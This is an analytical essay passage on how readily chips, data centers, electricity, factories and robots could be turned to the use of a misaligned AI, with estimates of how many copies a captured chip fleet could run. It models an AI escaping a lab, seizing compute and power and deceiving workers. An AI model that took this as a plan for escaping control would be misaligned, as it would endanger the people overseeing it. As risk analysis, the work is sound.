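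Trade controls provide more recent evidence of where civilian and military production overlap. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) examines goods that governments class as dual-use, meaning they have both military and civilian applications. Most are intermediate inputs, which firms buy to make other goods, and they cluster in categories such as machine tools, aerospace and chemicals. For example, computer-controlled machine tools make parts for both Iskander missiles and golf clubs, and magnets from the same Chinese city go into F-35 radars and Tesla seats.

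Alekseev and Lin also tested what predicts whether a good appears on a dual-use list. The share of its sales that goes directly to the military explained 35 percent of the variation. Adding indirect sales, such as steel that reaches the army inside a truck, raised the figure to 59 percent, and also including how easily buyers could find a substitute raised it to 85 percent. So a list of arms factories would miss much of the capital that arms production depends on.

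However, dual-use lists record what security officials think is worth restricting, not how long conversion takes, and that judgment changes with the political climate. The range of goods on the European Union's customs list has doubled in two decades, but the underlying technology probably did not become twice as convertible. The adjustment for substitutes also suggests that a material essential to weapons could stay off the lists if it is so common that a hostile country could buy it anywhere.

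### Consumer drones and modern weapons

Some finished consumer goods need very little conversion. Alekseev and Lin point to the war in Ukraine, where soldiers use inexpensive drones designed for amateur photography. These drones already fly, carry a camera and send pictures to their operator, which is most of what a soldier needs to scout a trench. The same production line serves both markets without retooling, because the conversion happens after the sale.

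Drones are a problem for any scheme that sorts the economy into dangerous capital goods and harmless consumer goods. People buy drones for enjoyment, yet a drone can be used in war sooner than a machine tool can, because it is a small general-purpose machine. Most consumer goods, such as dinner plates, are not machines of this kind.

Wanek doubts that converted production lines alone could make many of today's most sophisticated arms, which need specialized expertise and global supply chains that a 1940s tank did not. He sees more promise in civilian firms making simpler things in bulk, such as wheeled vehicles, small-caliber ammunition and commercial drones, or supplying parts to established arms makers. He lists the car industry as a candidate to make vehicles, engines and parts.

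In June 2025 a U.S. House panel proposed $131 million for a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, a group of commercial companies that would stand ready to switch to defense production. Wanek thinks the sum is too small to have much lasting effect. Even so, such a network would deliberately make civilian industry easier to convert, and whoever later controlled the factories, including a misaligned AI, would benefit from that preparation.

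### What wartime conversion relied on

The American effort had much help that an AI might not get. *Labor in the War*, a wartime government publication, describes the car industry's hundreds of thousands of trained workers and the joint union-management committees that helped convert its plants. After Pearl Harbor, car companies that had closely guarded their methods shared patents and production secrets. By July 1943, more than 22,000 companies, many of them small, were contributing to the industry's defense contracts.

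That willingness depended on the war. In 1941 the companies were enjoying a sales boom, and many of their workers feared that conversion would cost them their jobs. People who knew they were arming a hostile AI would presumably be far less cooperative than either group. An AI could deceive them, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027. Otherwise it would need robots to do the toolmakers' work, and the American experience doesn't show how well that would go.

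In other respects, an AI might convert industry faster than the United States did. The government and manufacturers spent much of 1940 and 1941 bargaining over contracts, profits and authority. An AI that already directed the plants could skip this bargaining and do in days some of the design work that took Ford's engineers months. But it would still have to wait for machine tools, materials and buildings. The wartime precedent therefore supports AI 2027's rapid switch to making robots only if the robots resemble what the plants already make, or if the tools needed to make them are already available.

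The United States was also safe from enemy bombers while it converted its factories. *Industrial Mobilization* lists the two oceans that protected it among the country's most important advantages, along with its raw materials and skilled labor. An AI at war with the people around it would not have that protection. Its factories would sit half-converted for months in known places, dependent on power lines and roads that its opponents could cut.

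## AI chips, data centers and their electricity

The usual reason for treating AI chips as the most directly convertible asset in the buildout is that a data center can change jobs in minutes. An AI chip does whatever arithmetic its software specifies, so a chip used to answer customers' questions can run a different program in the same rack and on the same power supply. American car makers, by comparison, took about five months to clear their lines for war work, and much longer to reach high output.

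Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, describes AI chips as processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Designers have cut the precision of this arithmetic from 32 bits per number to 8 or even 4, which makes the chips faster at AI but doesn't help with jobs that need many digits, such as some physical simulations. The chips are still convertible because nearly all AI models need the same arithmetic, and a single model can do many kinds of cognitive work. They can therefore switch between these kinds of work without new hardware, whereas a press in a car plant needs a new die to stamp a different part.

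One large data center has already passed from one AI company to another this way. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) trained its model Grok 4 at Colossus 1, a site in Memphis, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Epoch AI now lists the site's user as Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models. Nobody had to auction or ship the chips, as the owners of the closed aerospace plants did with their machine tools. Such changes are routine because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that even a world running few AIs would be, in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," because anyone able to rent a lot of computing could quickly create many.

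Chips of different makes are less interchangeable. Software written for Nvidia's chips does not run unchanged on Google's or Huawei's, so an AI that took over a mixed fleet would first have to do some programming. But it could do that work itself, whereas Ford had to wait for others to build its machine tools.

### From customers to copies

When a data center switches from inference (running a finished model) for customers to inference for a misaligned AI, the main change is who writes the requests. If the misaligned AI is the model already serving the customers, it does not have to load anything. Otherwise it must copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, onto the chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes this kind of hardware using Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, which a network link of 100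 gigabits per second could carry in 40 seconds. They fit easily in the 13.4 terabytes of fast memory on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

The rest of the memory holds intermediate results for the requests in progress. Models handle text in tokens, which are pieces of words. A model first reads the whole input and stores some results for every token. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must reread the weights and the stored results for each one. Reading the weights takes the same time for one user as for several hundred, so operators serve many users at once. In Epoch AI's basic calculation, if each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, adding users increases a GB200 rack's output up to about 870 users, when the speed of the chips' arithmetic becomes the limit. A working copy of an AI makes the same demands on the chips as a user with the same requests, so equipment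 built to serve a mass market in chatbots is also suited to running many AI copies.

Those copies would probably work on longer tasks than chatbot users request. Epoch AI cites data showing that the average query has about 6,000 tokens of input and the average coding request about 25,000, while long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. Stored results for 8,000 tokens take about 280 megabytes per user, so 128,000 tokens would take about 4.5 gigabytes. Longer inputs also require more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips would produce one-fortieth as many tokens with inputs of 128,000 tokens as with inputs of 8,000. A fleet that moved from short chats to long projects would therefore lose most of its token output.

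Customers are already pushing AI hardware toward long projects. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an Epoch AI index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, accounting for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, one of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips is worth eight older H200s, although its lead in peak arithmetic is much smaller. The index measures potential performance, and in a test with the newer model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. Still, the chips that companies buy to run agents for their customers are also the hardware that a population of AI copies would need.

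### From inference to training

An AI that wanted to improve itself or build a successor would also need training, the process that makes a model. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats computing as one stock that society divides between training larger models and running more copies of existing ones. That is reasonable over years, when owners can buy and rearrange equipment, but the differences between training and running models matter more over weeks.

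Training spreads one model across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so slow links can leave most of them idle. Training also takes more memory than running a model, because the chips must store how each weight is changing as well as the weight itself. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte to run Kimi K2.6. Training a model with a trillion weights would then take about 16 terabytes, more than a GB200 rack holds. Scattered racks that serve customers well may therefore be poor at training, while a large site with fast links can do either job. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Ostrovsky expects that developers could also train across several data centers joined by fiber-optic cable, so they may not always need one large site.

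After training a model on text, developers usually improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Producing the attempts is inference, so chips with poor links between them could still do much of this second stage, even though they would struggle with the first.

Training a frontier model takes a small share of the existing stock of AI chips. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training at around 10^26 operations, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less. A GB200 rack can do 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second at 4-bit precision, and roughly half as many at 8 bits. If training used a third of the 8-bit capacity, 1,000 racks would finish 10^26 operations in about ten days. Those 1,000 racks are about 2 percent of the racks of this type and its successor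 that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

Converting chips in the other direction, from training models to running them, is easier. Epoch AI found that, for leading designs since Nvidia's V100, a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The chips stay in wide use after that, and many of them run models.

### The stock and its growth

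Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them by the end of 2025. Nvidia made about half of these chips, which provided over 66 percent of the computing capacity. Analysts add up chips of different strengths by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Stanford University's AI Index puts the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*.

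Company accounts show the same growth in dollars. According to Epoch AI's tabulation, Nvidia's data center revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later. Revenue for the first three quarters of the next fiscal year was $131.4 billion.

The new capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* adds that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than a tenth of the world total at the start of the year. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the world's total stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold measured by peak arithmetic but 4.6-fold on the index for agent work. If peak arithmetic kept growing at the 2.6-fold rate, the stock would reach roughly 45 million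 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

The split of the stock between training and inference is less clear. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and most of the rest went to experiments.

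OpenAI's split may not be typical of the industry. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or a little over a third of Stanford's total. As Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues, much of the world's AI computing lies outside the top labs. If an AI escaped one lab's control, other organizations would hold most of the world's chips, but the software running on those chips would be no harder to change.

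### From chips to copies

Karnofsky reached his several hundred million copies from an assumed cost of training. Current figures allow a more direct calculation:

*N* = *C* × *p* / *s*

*N* is the number of copies, *C* the number of chips, *p* the output of each chip in tokens per second, and *s* the output that one working copy needs.

At the end of 2025, the world had about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40 percent of its AI computing. Epoch AI checked its theoretical model of these chips against 111 real inference runs and lowered its estimates to fit. If every chip ran Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token inputs, they would produce about 6 billion tokens per second, or 1,760 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the slowest speed users find acceptable is 35 tokens per second. At that speed, each chip would run about 50 copies of the model, and all 3.4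 million chips would run about 170 million.

Karnofsky's assumption that each human-level copy needs 10^14 operations per second gives a similar answer. The same chips have a combined peak of about 4.2 × 10^22 operations per second at 4-bit precision, enough to run about 420 million copies if nothing slowed the chips down. The agreement is partly luck, because Kimi K2.6 is not the human-level system he had in mind. Epoch AI rates Kimi close to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

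Each row in the table below changes only one assumption. The idle-time figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which assumes that working inference chips in China are busy 55 percent of the time. The larger-model figure comes from a commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, who guesses that Anthropic's Mythos uses about 800 billion weights for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion, so that row divides the output by 25.

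| Assumption changed | Copies |
|---|---|
| None (25,000-token inputs, 35 tokens per second) | 170 million |
| Inputs of 8,000 tokens | 570 million |
| Inputs of 128,000 tokens | 14 million |
| Each copy writes 10 tokens per second | 600 million |
| Chips busy 55 percent of the time | 94 million |
| Model uses 25 times as many weights per token | 7 million |
| AI controls a tenth of the chips | 17 million |
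| One year of growth at Epoch AI's 3.4-fold rate | 580 million |

Combining the unfavorable assumptions (long inputs, idle time, a large model and a tenth of the chips) leaves about 30,000 copies. Short inputs, slow copies and a year's growth together give nearly 7 billion, more than the world's working-age population.

The number of chips is the least uncertain part of this calculation. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have a 90 percent range that spans a factor of about two, while the length of the inputs alone changes the result by a factor of 40. Some assumptions would also shift in the AI's favor once it was in charge. For example, it could do its own work at night on chips that would otherwise sit idle while customers sleep.

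A copy is also a poor unit for comparison with people. A copy that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, more than four times a normal working week. Karnofsky also notes that an AI might prefer fewer copies of a larger model. The 7 million copies in the larger-model row might do more than the 170 million in the first row if the work is hard enough that the smaller model keeps failing.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

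The same AI chips may do several times as much next year as they do now, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The paper puts models and tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests.

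The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. If developers cut both equally, a sixfold saving in training makes the model about 2.4 times smaller, since 2.4 × 2.4 is about 6. The same chips could then run about 2.4 times as many copies, rather than six times as many. If this saving recurred every year, 170 million copies would become about 400 million after one year and 2.5 billion after three, with no new chips. Separate improvements in how chips run models would raise these numbers further.

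Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He compares capability with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). In his figures, reported in IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. So an AI with a captured fleet might make itself considerably more capable through reinforcement learning, without repeating pretraining.

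The AI might still be unable to keep up the sixfold rate, because researchers achieved it while their supply of chips was growing quickly. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some improvements also show their value only in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at 10 to 50 times in large models, and reports that some other methods did little for small models or even made them worse. An AI with only a few chips might test such a method and wrongly discard it. But a limited supply does not stop progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which US export controls had cut off from the best chips, did the final training of its V3 model with about 2.8 million chip-hours, which ten thousand chips could supply in under 12 days.

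The recovery fraction for AI chips is close to 1 from the start, but it doesn't account for later gains in what the same chips can do. An AI that captured a fleet in January could have the equivalent of a much larger one by December.

### Electricity as a general input

Electricity needs even less conversion than chips do, because the same current will run a data center, a steel furnace or a drone charger. The limit is whether wires with enough capacity reach the new use.

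According to the Stanford figures in Business Today, AI data centers could draw about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The chips accounted for 11.8 gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment for the rest. These are upper limits, because Epoch AI estimates capacity by multiplying the chips' maximum rated power by 2.5, as if every chip were running at full load.

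The same multiplier gives a rough figure for the power each copy needs. A chip draws around 1,000 watts, or 2,500 with its share of the overhead. The chip in the worked example ran 50 copies, so each copy needs about 50 watts. A copy with inputs of 128,000 tokens would need about 600 watts. At 50 watts each, one gigawatt would support 20 million copies. The largest US power plant, at around 7 gigawatts, could support 140 million if there were enough chips nearby.

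An AI that only wanted to keep running would need very little of the world's power industry. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* includes a scenario in which all data centers use 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, with AI centers using about half of that. The AI would easily have enough power stations, but it would be harder to keep a few of them running, along with the lines that connect them to the chips.

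Gas plants usually burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline, so a fault at a distant pumping station can stop them. A nuclear reactor commonly runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings but needs skilled operators throughout. Solar panels need no fuel but produce nothing at night, and Ostrovsky points out that today's battery systems run down after a few hours. All of these plants, along with the transformers and power lines, need spare parts and repair crews.

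The grid also has to match supply to demand second by second, and AI data centers make this harder. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that their server load repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. If people suddenly stopped using power, the remaining demand would consist largely of these unsteady loads. But an AI that ran both the chips and the grid could slow some of its own work whenever supply ran short. According to Ostrovsky, if US data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak times, the grid would recover 76 gigawatts of spare capacity.

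In a war, an AI could divert power from chips to factories. Ostrovsky writes that if current trends continue, US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while all of US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. If the AI switched off half its chips, industry could use about 40 percent more electricity. But the AI would first have to build power lines to the factories, or build the factories beside the data centers.

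### On-site turbines and the grid

Many AI companies cannot get a grid connection as quickly as they want, so they have turned to generating power on site, typically with natural gas. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. At 50 watts per copy, that site could run nearly 3 million copies of an AI. Partly because of such turbines, the nonrenewable share of data centers' energy rose from about 60 percent in 2020 to about 65 percent in 2026, compared with about 57 percent for the US grid as a whole. Ostrovsky thinks the share may fall by 2030 as more sites connect to the grid.

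On-site power would be very useful to a misaligned AI because the local utility cannot cut it off. A site with its own turbines is close to the "AI headquarters" that Karnofsky imagines. But its fuel is easier to cut off, since a single pipeline may feed the turbines and anyone who reaches the valve can close it. A site on the grid can draw on hundreds of plants and keep running when several fail, but it depends on far more people and equipment, and the grid operator can disconnect it.

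On-site generation is also less convertible than grid power. A gas turbine at a data center can supply only that data center unless somebody builds a line out, while a plant on the grid can supply a chip factory one week and an arms plant the next. An AI preparing for survival might therefore encourage its owners to build self-contained sites, while one expecting a long war would do better with a strong grid, and either choice would look like an ordinary business decision.

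The biggest projects may need more power than a single site can generate. Ostrovsky estimates that training a frontier model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than any single US power plant can produce. A company could split the work among several sites with their own turbines, but the AI would then depend on the cables connecting those sites.

### Plans without hands

All this computing produces only text, designs, software and control signals. Even a hundred million copies of an AI cannot move anything unless a robot or a person acts on their output. If an AI's plans all need the same machine shop, more copies will only improve the plans while they wait for the shop. GATE allows for this kind of bottleneck, since the economy it models also needs ordinary capital and can include resources, such as land, that no investment can increase.

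Karnofsky replies that people would be right to worry about a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization using only the Internet. He adds that AIs could operate robots or weapons remotely and work with people, some of them unwitting, to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. His comparison works best while human society is running normally, with workers to hire and networked machines. After a collapse, the extra AI copies would have few people to persuade and few working systems to break into.

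The objection is therefore stronger for some ends than for others. An AI that wants to survive values chips partly because it runs on them, whatever else they can do. In a conflict, chips matter a great deal if the fighting consists of hacking, deception and weapons design, but much less once it shifts to shells and drones.

Extra chips also matter less if a very capable AI needs only a few, which depends on what it has to do without people. By Epoch AI's figures, a single GB200 rack with short inputs produces about 400,000 tokens per second, enough to run more than 11,000 copies of an AI. If that many copies were enough, almost any large data center would have the chips the AI needed, and building more would make little difference to the danger.

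### Failure and age

Chips fail often enough that large users plan for it. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and faults in the chips' fast memory caused another 72. At that rate, a chip has roughly a 9 percent chance of such a fault in a year. Many of these faults need only a restart or a repair, so the share of chips permanently lost would be lower.

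Even if every fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced it, half the chips would still be working after about seven years. Losing chips would also disrupt inference less than training, because one broken chip can halt thousands of others in a training run until engineers isolate it, but during inference it stops only the copies of the model running on its own machine or rack. An AI that could no longer train new models might therefore keep running old ones for years.

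That estimate assumes that everything around the chips still works. According to the IEA, each rack gives off as much heat as 30 natural gas boilers, so a failed pump can stop a rack of working chips within minutes. People now replace the pumps, cables and power supplies. An AI could take parts from failed racks for a while, but new chips come almost entirely from one Taiwanese company and its suppliers. Replacing that supply would be a far larger task than running a data center.

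A five-year-old chip that hasn't failed can run a given model as fast as it did when new. Owners stop using it for frontier work mainly because newer chips do more for the same money and power. Relying on old chips would be a serious disadvantage for an AI that still had rivals, though it would hardly matter to one that had outlasted them. If the rest of the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, an AI that held a tenth of all chips and could get no more would have less than 1 percent of them after three years.

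## Robots and automated factories

An AI that outlasted people would need machines that could replace a data center's failed cooling pumps and, eventually, make new ones. How many of the buildout's robots and factories could help depends on how much has to change before a machine can take on a new task.

### From bottling lines to humanoids

An engineer who gives a machine a new task may have to change its program, its gripper or cutting tool, the fixtures that hold the work, the layout of the floor, or the machine itself. A new program is usually the easiest change to spread, because the same program can be copied to every identical machine. The table lists machines from most specialized to most general.

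| Machine | Similar task | What changes | Very different task | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling line | A taller bottle | Settings, guide rails, grippers | Packing circuit boards | Nearly every machine in the line |
| Welding cell | Another car door | Program, fixtures | Packing boxes | Program, gripper, fixtures, layout |
| Computer-controlled machine tool | Another pump part | Program, cutters, clamps | Stamping sheet steel | The machine |
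| Mobile robot with arms | Another kind of box | Instructions | Replacing a server's power supply | Program, probably the gripper |
| Humanoid | Another kind of box | Instructions | Replacing a server's power supply | Program, perhaps the hands |

A bottling line is hard to change because its rails, spacing wheels, and filling and capping heads are shaped to fit one bottle. In a welding cell, a fenced area where robot arms join metal parts, the arms are fairly general, but the fixtures that hold the parts fit only one door design. A machine tool can cut almost any metal part that fits inside it, but it can only cut. A mobile robot travels to the work, so the layout matters less as long as the floor is flat. A humanoid robot can in principle also use stairs, doors and hand tools made for people.

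General-purpose robots are slower and less precise than specialized machines. A fast bottling line fills tens of thousands of bottles an hour, far more than any humanoid could, and no humanoid can file a steel shaft to within a hundredth of a millimeter. An AI that had only humanoids would still need machines from further up the table.

### Machines that can see and plan

Much of the specialization in past factories compensated for poor control. Industrial arms have had more precision and force than a human arm for over half a century, as Binder points out, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost. If a car door arrives two centimeters to the left, a blind arm welds in the wrong place, so engineers surrounded the arm with fixtures and feeders that put every part in exactly the same position. When the product changes, the arm may still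 be usable, but much of the equipment around it has to be scrapped.

When nobody could program a machine's motions in advance, a person could steer it. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons and undersea builders have worked in a similar way. So the hardware could already do skilled work with a competent controller, which most robots have never had. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that most robots run narrow, repetitive sequences, either pre-programmed or under remote control, and that transferring skills between robot bodies remains very difficult.

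With a camera and a capable model, a robot can look for the part, choose a grip and try again if the part slips. It still needs a clamp when it drills, and a smarter model doesn't make a bottle-filling head useful for packing circuit boards. But customization was by far the largest obstacle to resale that Kermani and Ma measured, and AI removes the customization that was needed because machines couldn't see.

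AI could also push factories toward specialization. Binder notes that production requires dexterity today because people designed it around workers with hands, whereas a robot could carry a tool directly on its arm. An AI that could design a special-purpose machine in an afternoon might order many of them. The resulting factory would be harder to convert, although the same AI could design replacement machines just as quickly.

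### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

A robot arm without vision cannot pick loose parts out of a bin, because nothing holds the parts in place. Google DeepMind's newest robot model has now done this job in working car factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces it as a vision-language-action model, meaning that it turns camera images and instructions into movements.

Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a trial of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins and put them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, correcting gaps on its own. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, which is impressive for a pilot but low for a car line. If that figure applies to each bracket, about a third of ten-bracket trays would contain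 a mistake.

Training time is more relevant to convertibility than the success rate. Apptronik's chief executive said that the models improved greatly in a few weeks of further training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the same model also runs the Franka Duo, a pair of arms with two-finger grippers. DeepMind tried it in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the previous version, from July 2026, could adapt to a new machine in a few hours, though it was still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

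AI already does part of this retraining. Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulated trials from one filmed scene and helped researchers work out why tasks failed. A misaligned AI would need the same kind of help to retrain robots for new jobs, and could provide it itself.

### Language models in control of a humanoid

DeepMind built its model for robots, but Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models, which controlled a robot by writing and running code. The robot was a simulated Unitree G1, a child-sized humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes for each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

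OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The failures were concentrated in a few tasks. In every navigation episode, all nine models walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, and Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

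Grasping was the main problem. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model did get a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test, seven of the nine models at least once broke a dish they knew was fragile.

The practice rounds also roughly measure conversion time. Where a model succeeded, five attempts and a file of notes were enough to give the robot a new job, and anyone could copy that file to other robots of the same design. Real robots would probably need more practice than simulated ones. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface until it met a high-friction carpet. The engineers then bought many carpets.

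Better control software can help even if the model and the robot stay the same. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median time of four minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the gain is large, and an AI can write control software itself.

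In Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение*, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says the largest obstacle is now the "last millimeter", the mismatch between what the model commands and what the robot physically does, rather than reasoning and planning. He expects the industry to solve it within a year or two. He sells robots, so he has reason to be optimistic, but the dishes and laundry fit his diagnosis.

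### How many robots there are

Most robots now at work are much less general than a G1. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the stock of industrial robots grew 9 percent in 2025 to a record, and ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) gives the federation's forecasts for industrial robots. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* includes the federation's first count of humanoids and a forecast from Bank of America. Hindustan Times' *What the robots are telling us* has more recent humanoid figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global.

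| Robots | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | 5.08 million | 2025 | DCNews |
| Industrial robots installed | 603,000 | 2025 | DCNews |
| Industrial robots installed (forecast) | 655,000 | 2026 | ABC Color |
| Industrial robots installed (forecast) | 806,000 | 2029 | ABC Color |
| Humanoids sold for industrial and professional use | 7,000 | 2025 | DCNews |
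| Humanoids shipped | 19,100 | First half of 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Humanoids shipped (forecast) | 60,000 | 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Humanoids shipped (Bank of America forecast) | 1.2 million | 2030 | DCNews |

Counts of humanoid robots differ. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to nearly triple in 2026, which implies a little over 20,000 in 2025, about three times the federation's number. The federation's narrower definition may explain some of the gap. On either count, industrial robots outnumber humanoids by more than fifty to one. Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 do no ordinary work because their owners bought them to generate training data for AI models. Car makers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten.

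An AI that took over today's robots would therefore get mainly stationary arms. It could raise the recovery fractions of many of them by adding cameras and better software, without building new arms, much as better algorithms get more from the same chips.

The AI's location would also matter a great deal. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, and American factories installed about 38,400. Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, account for around 75 percent of humanoid robot shipments, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder*.

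### A six-week payback

Binder expects many more robots because they would pay for themselves quickly. He supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour. The robot would then earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

The price is realistic. Unitree sells the G1 for around $13,500, and the 2026 forecast of 60,000 humanoids and $1.6 billion in revenue works out at about $27,000 each. The other assumptions are less secure, and a fuller version of the sum shows how much they matter:

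weeks to payback = *P* / [(*s* × *w* − *c*) × *h*]

Here *P* is the price of the robot, *w* the hourly cost of a worker, *s* the robot's speed relative to the worker's, *c* the robot's hourly running cost, and *h* the hours it works each week. Binder assumes *s* = 1, *c* = 0 and *h* = 168. If the robot worked at half a person's speed for 80 hours a week, payback would take 25 weeks, which most companies would still consider excellent.

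In Robocurve's improved setup, AI processing cost an average of $12.72 for an attempt that typically took four minutes, or roughly $190 an hour. At that rate, a robot would never pay for itself even if it worked as fast as a person, and this one was much slower, since a person can stand up three bottles in a few seconds. Binder argues that AI is usually far cheaper than people on tasks it can already do, and that the cost of a given level of capability falls rapidly. If the hourly cost fell to $19 and the robot matched a person's speed, it would pay for itself in about 16 weeks.

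Payback would matter to a misaligned AI only because it determines how many general-purpose robots people will buy for ordinary reasons before anything goes wrong. A company that expects its products to change would also prefer a robot it can move to the next job, just as the car plant that Ramey and Shapiro visited paid extra for machine tools it could easily reconfigure. Such purchases can make an industry more convertible without anyone planning it.

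### Maintenance and combat

A data center is one of the easiest workplaces for a robot because the floor is flat, the layout rarely changes and there are charging points nearby. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot under its control would probably need a small local model in case the connection failed. This matters little inside a data center, where the large model can run on a rack a few meters away.

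Hands are the bigger problem, because a robot that can walk to a failed server but can't pick up a plate will probably struggle to unplug a cable without damaging the one next to it. Robots that maintain chips also need maintenance. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, one robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, but another lost a leg in mid-sprint, many tripped, and the organizers carried damaged robots off on stretchers. Without people, other robots would have to collect and repair them.

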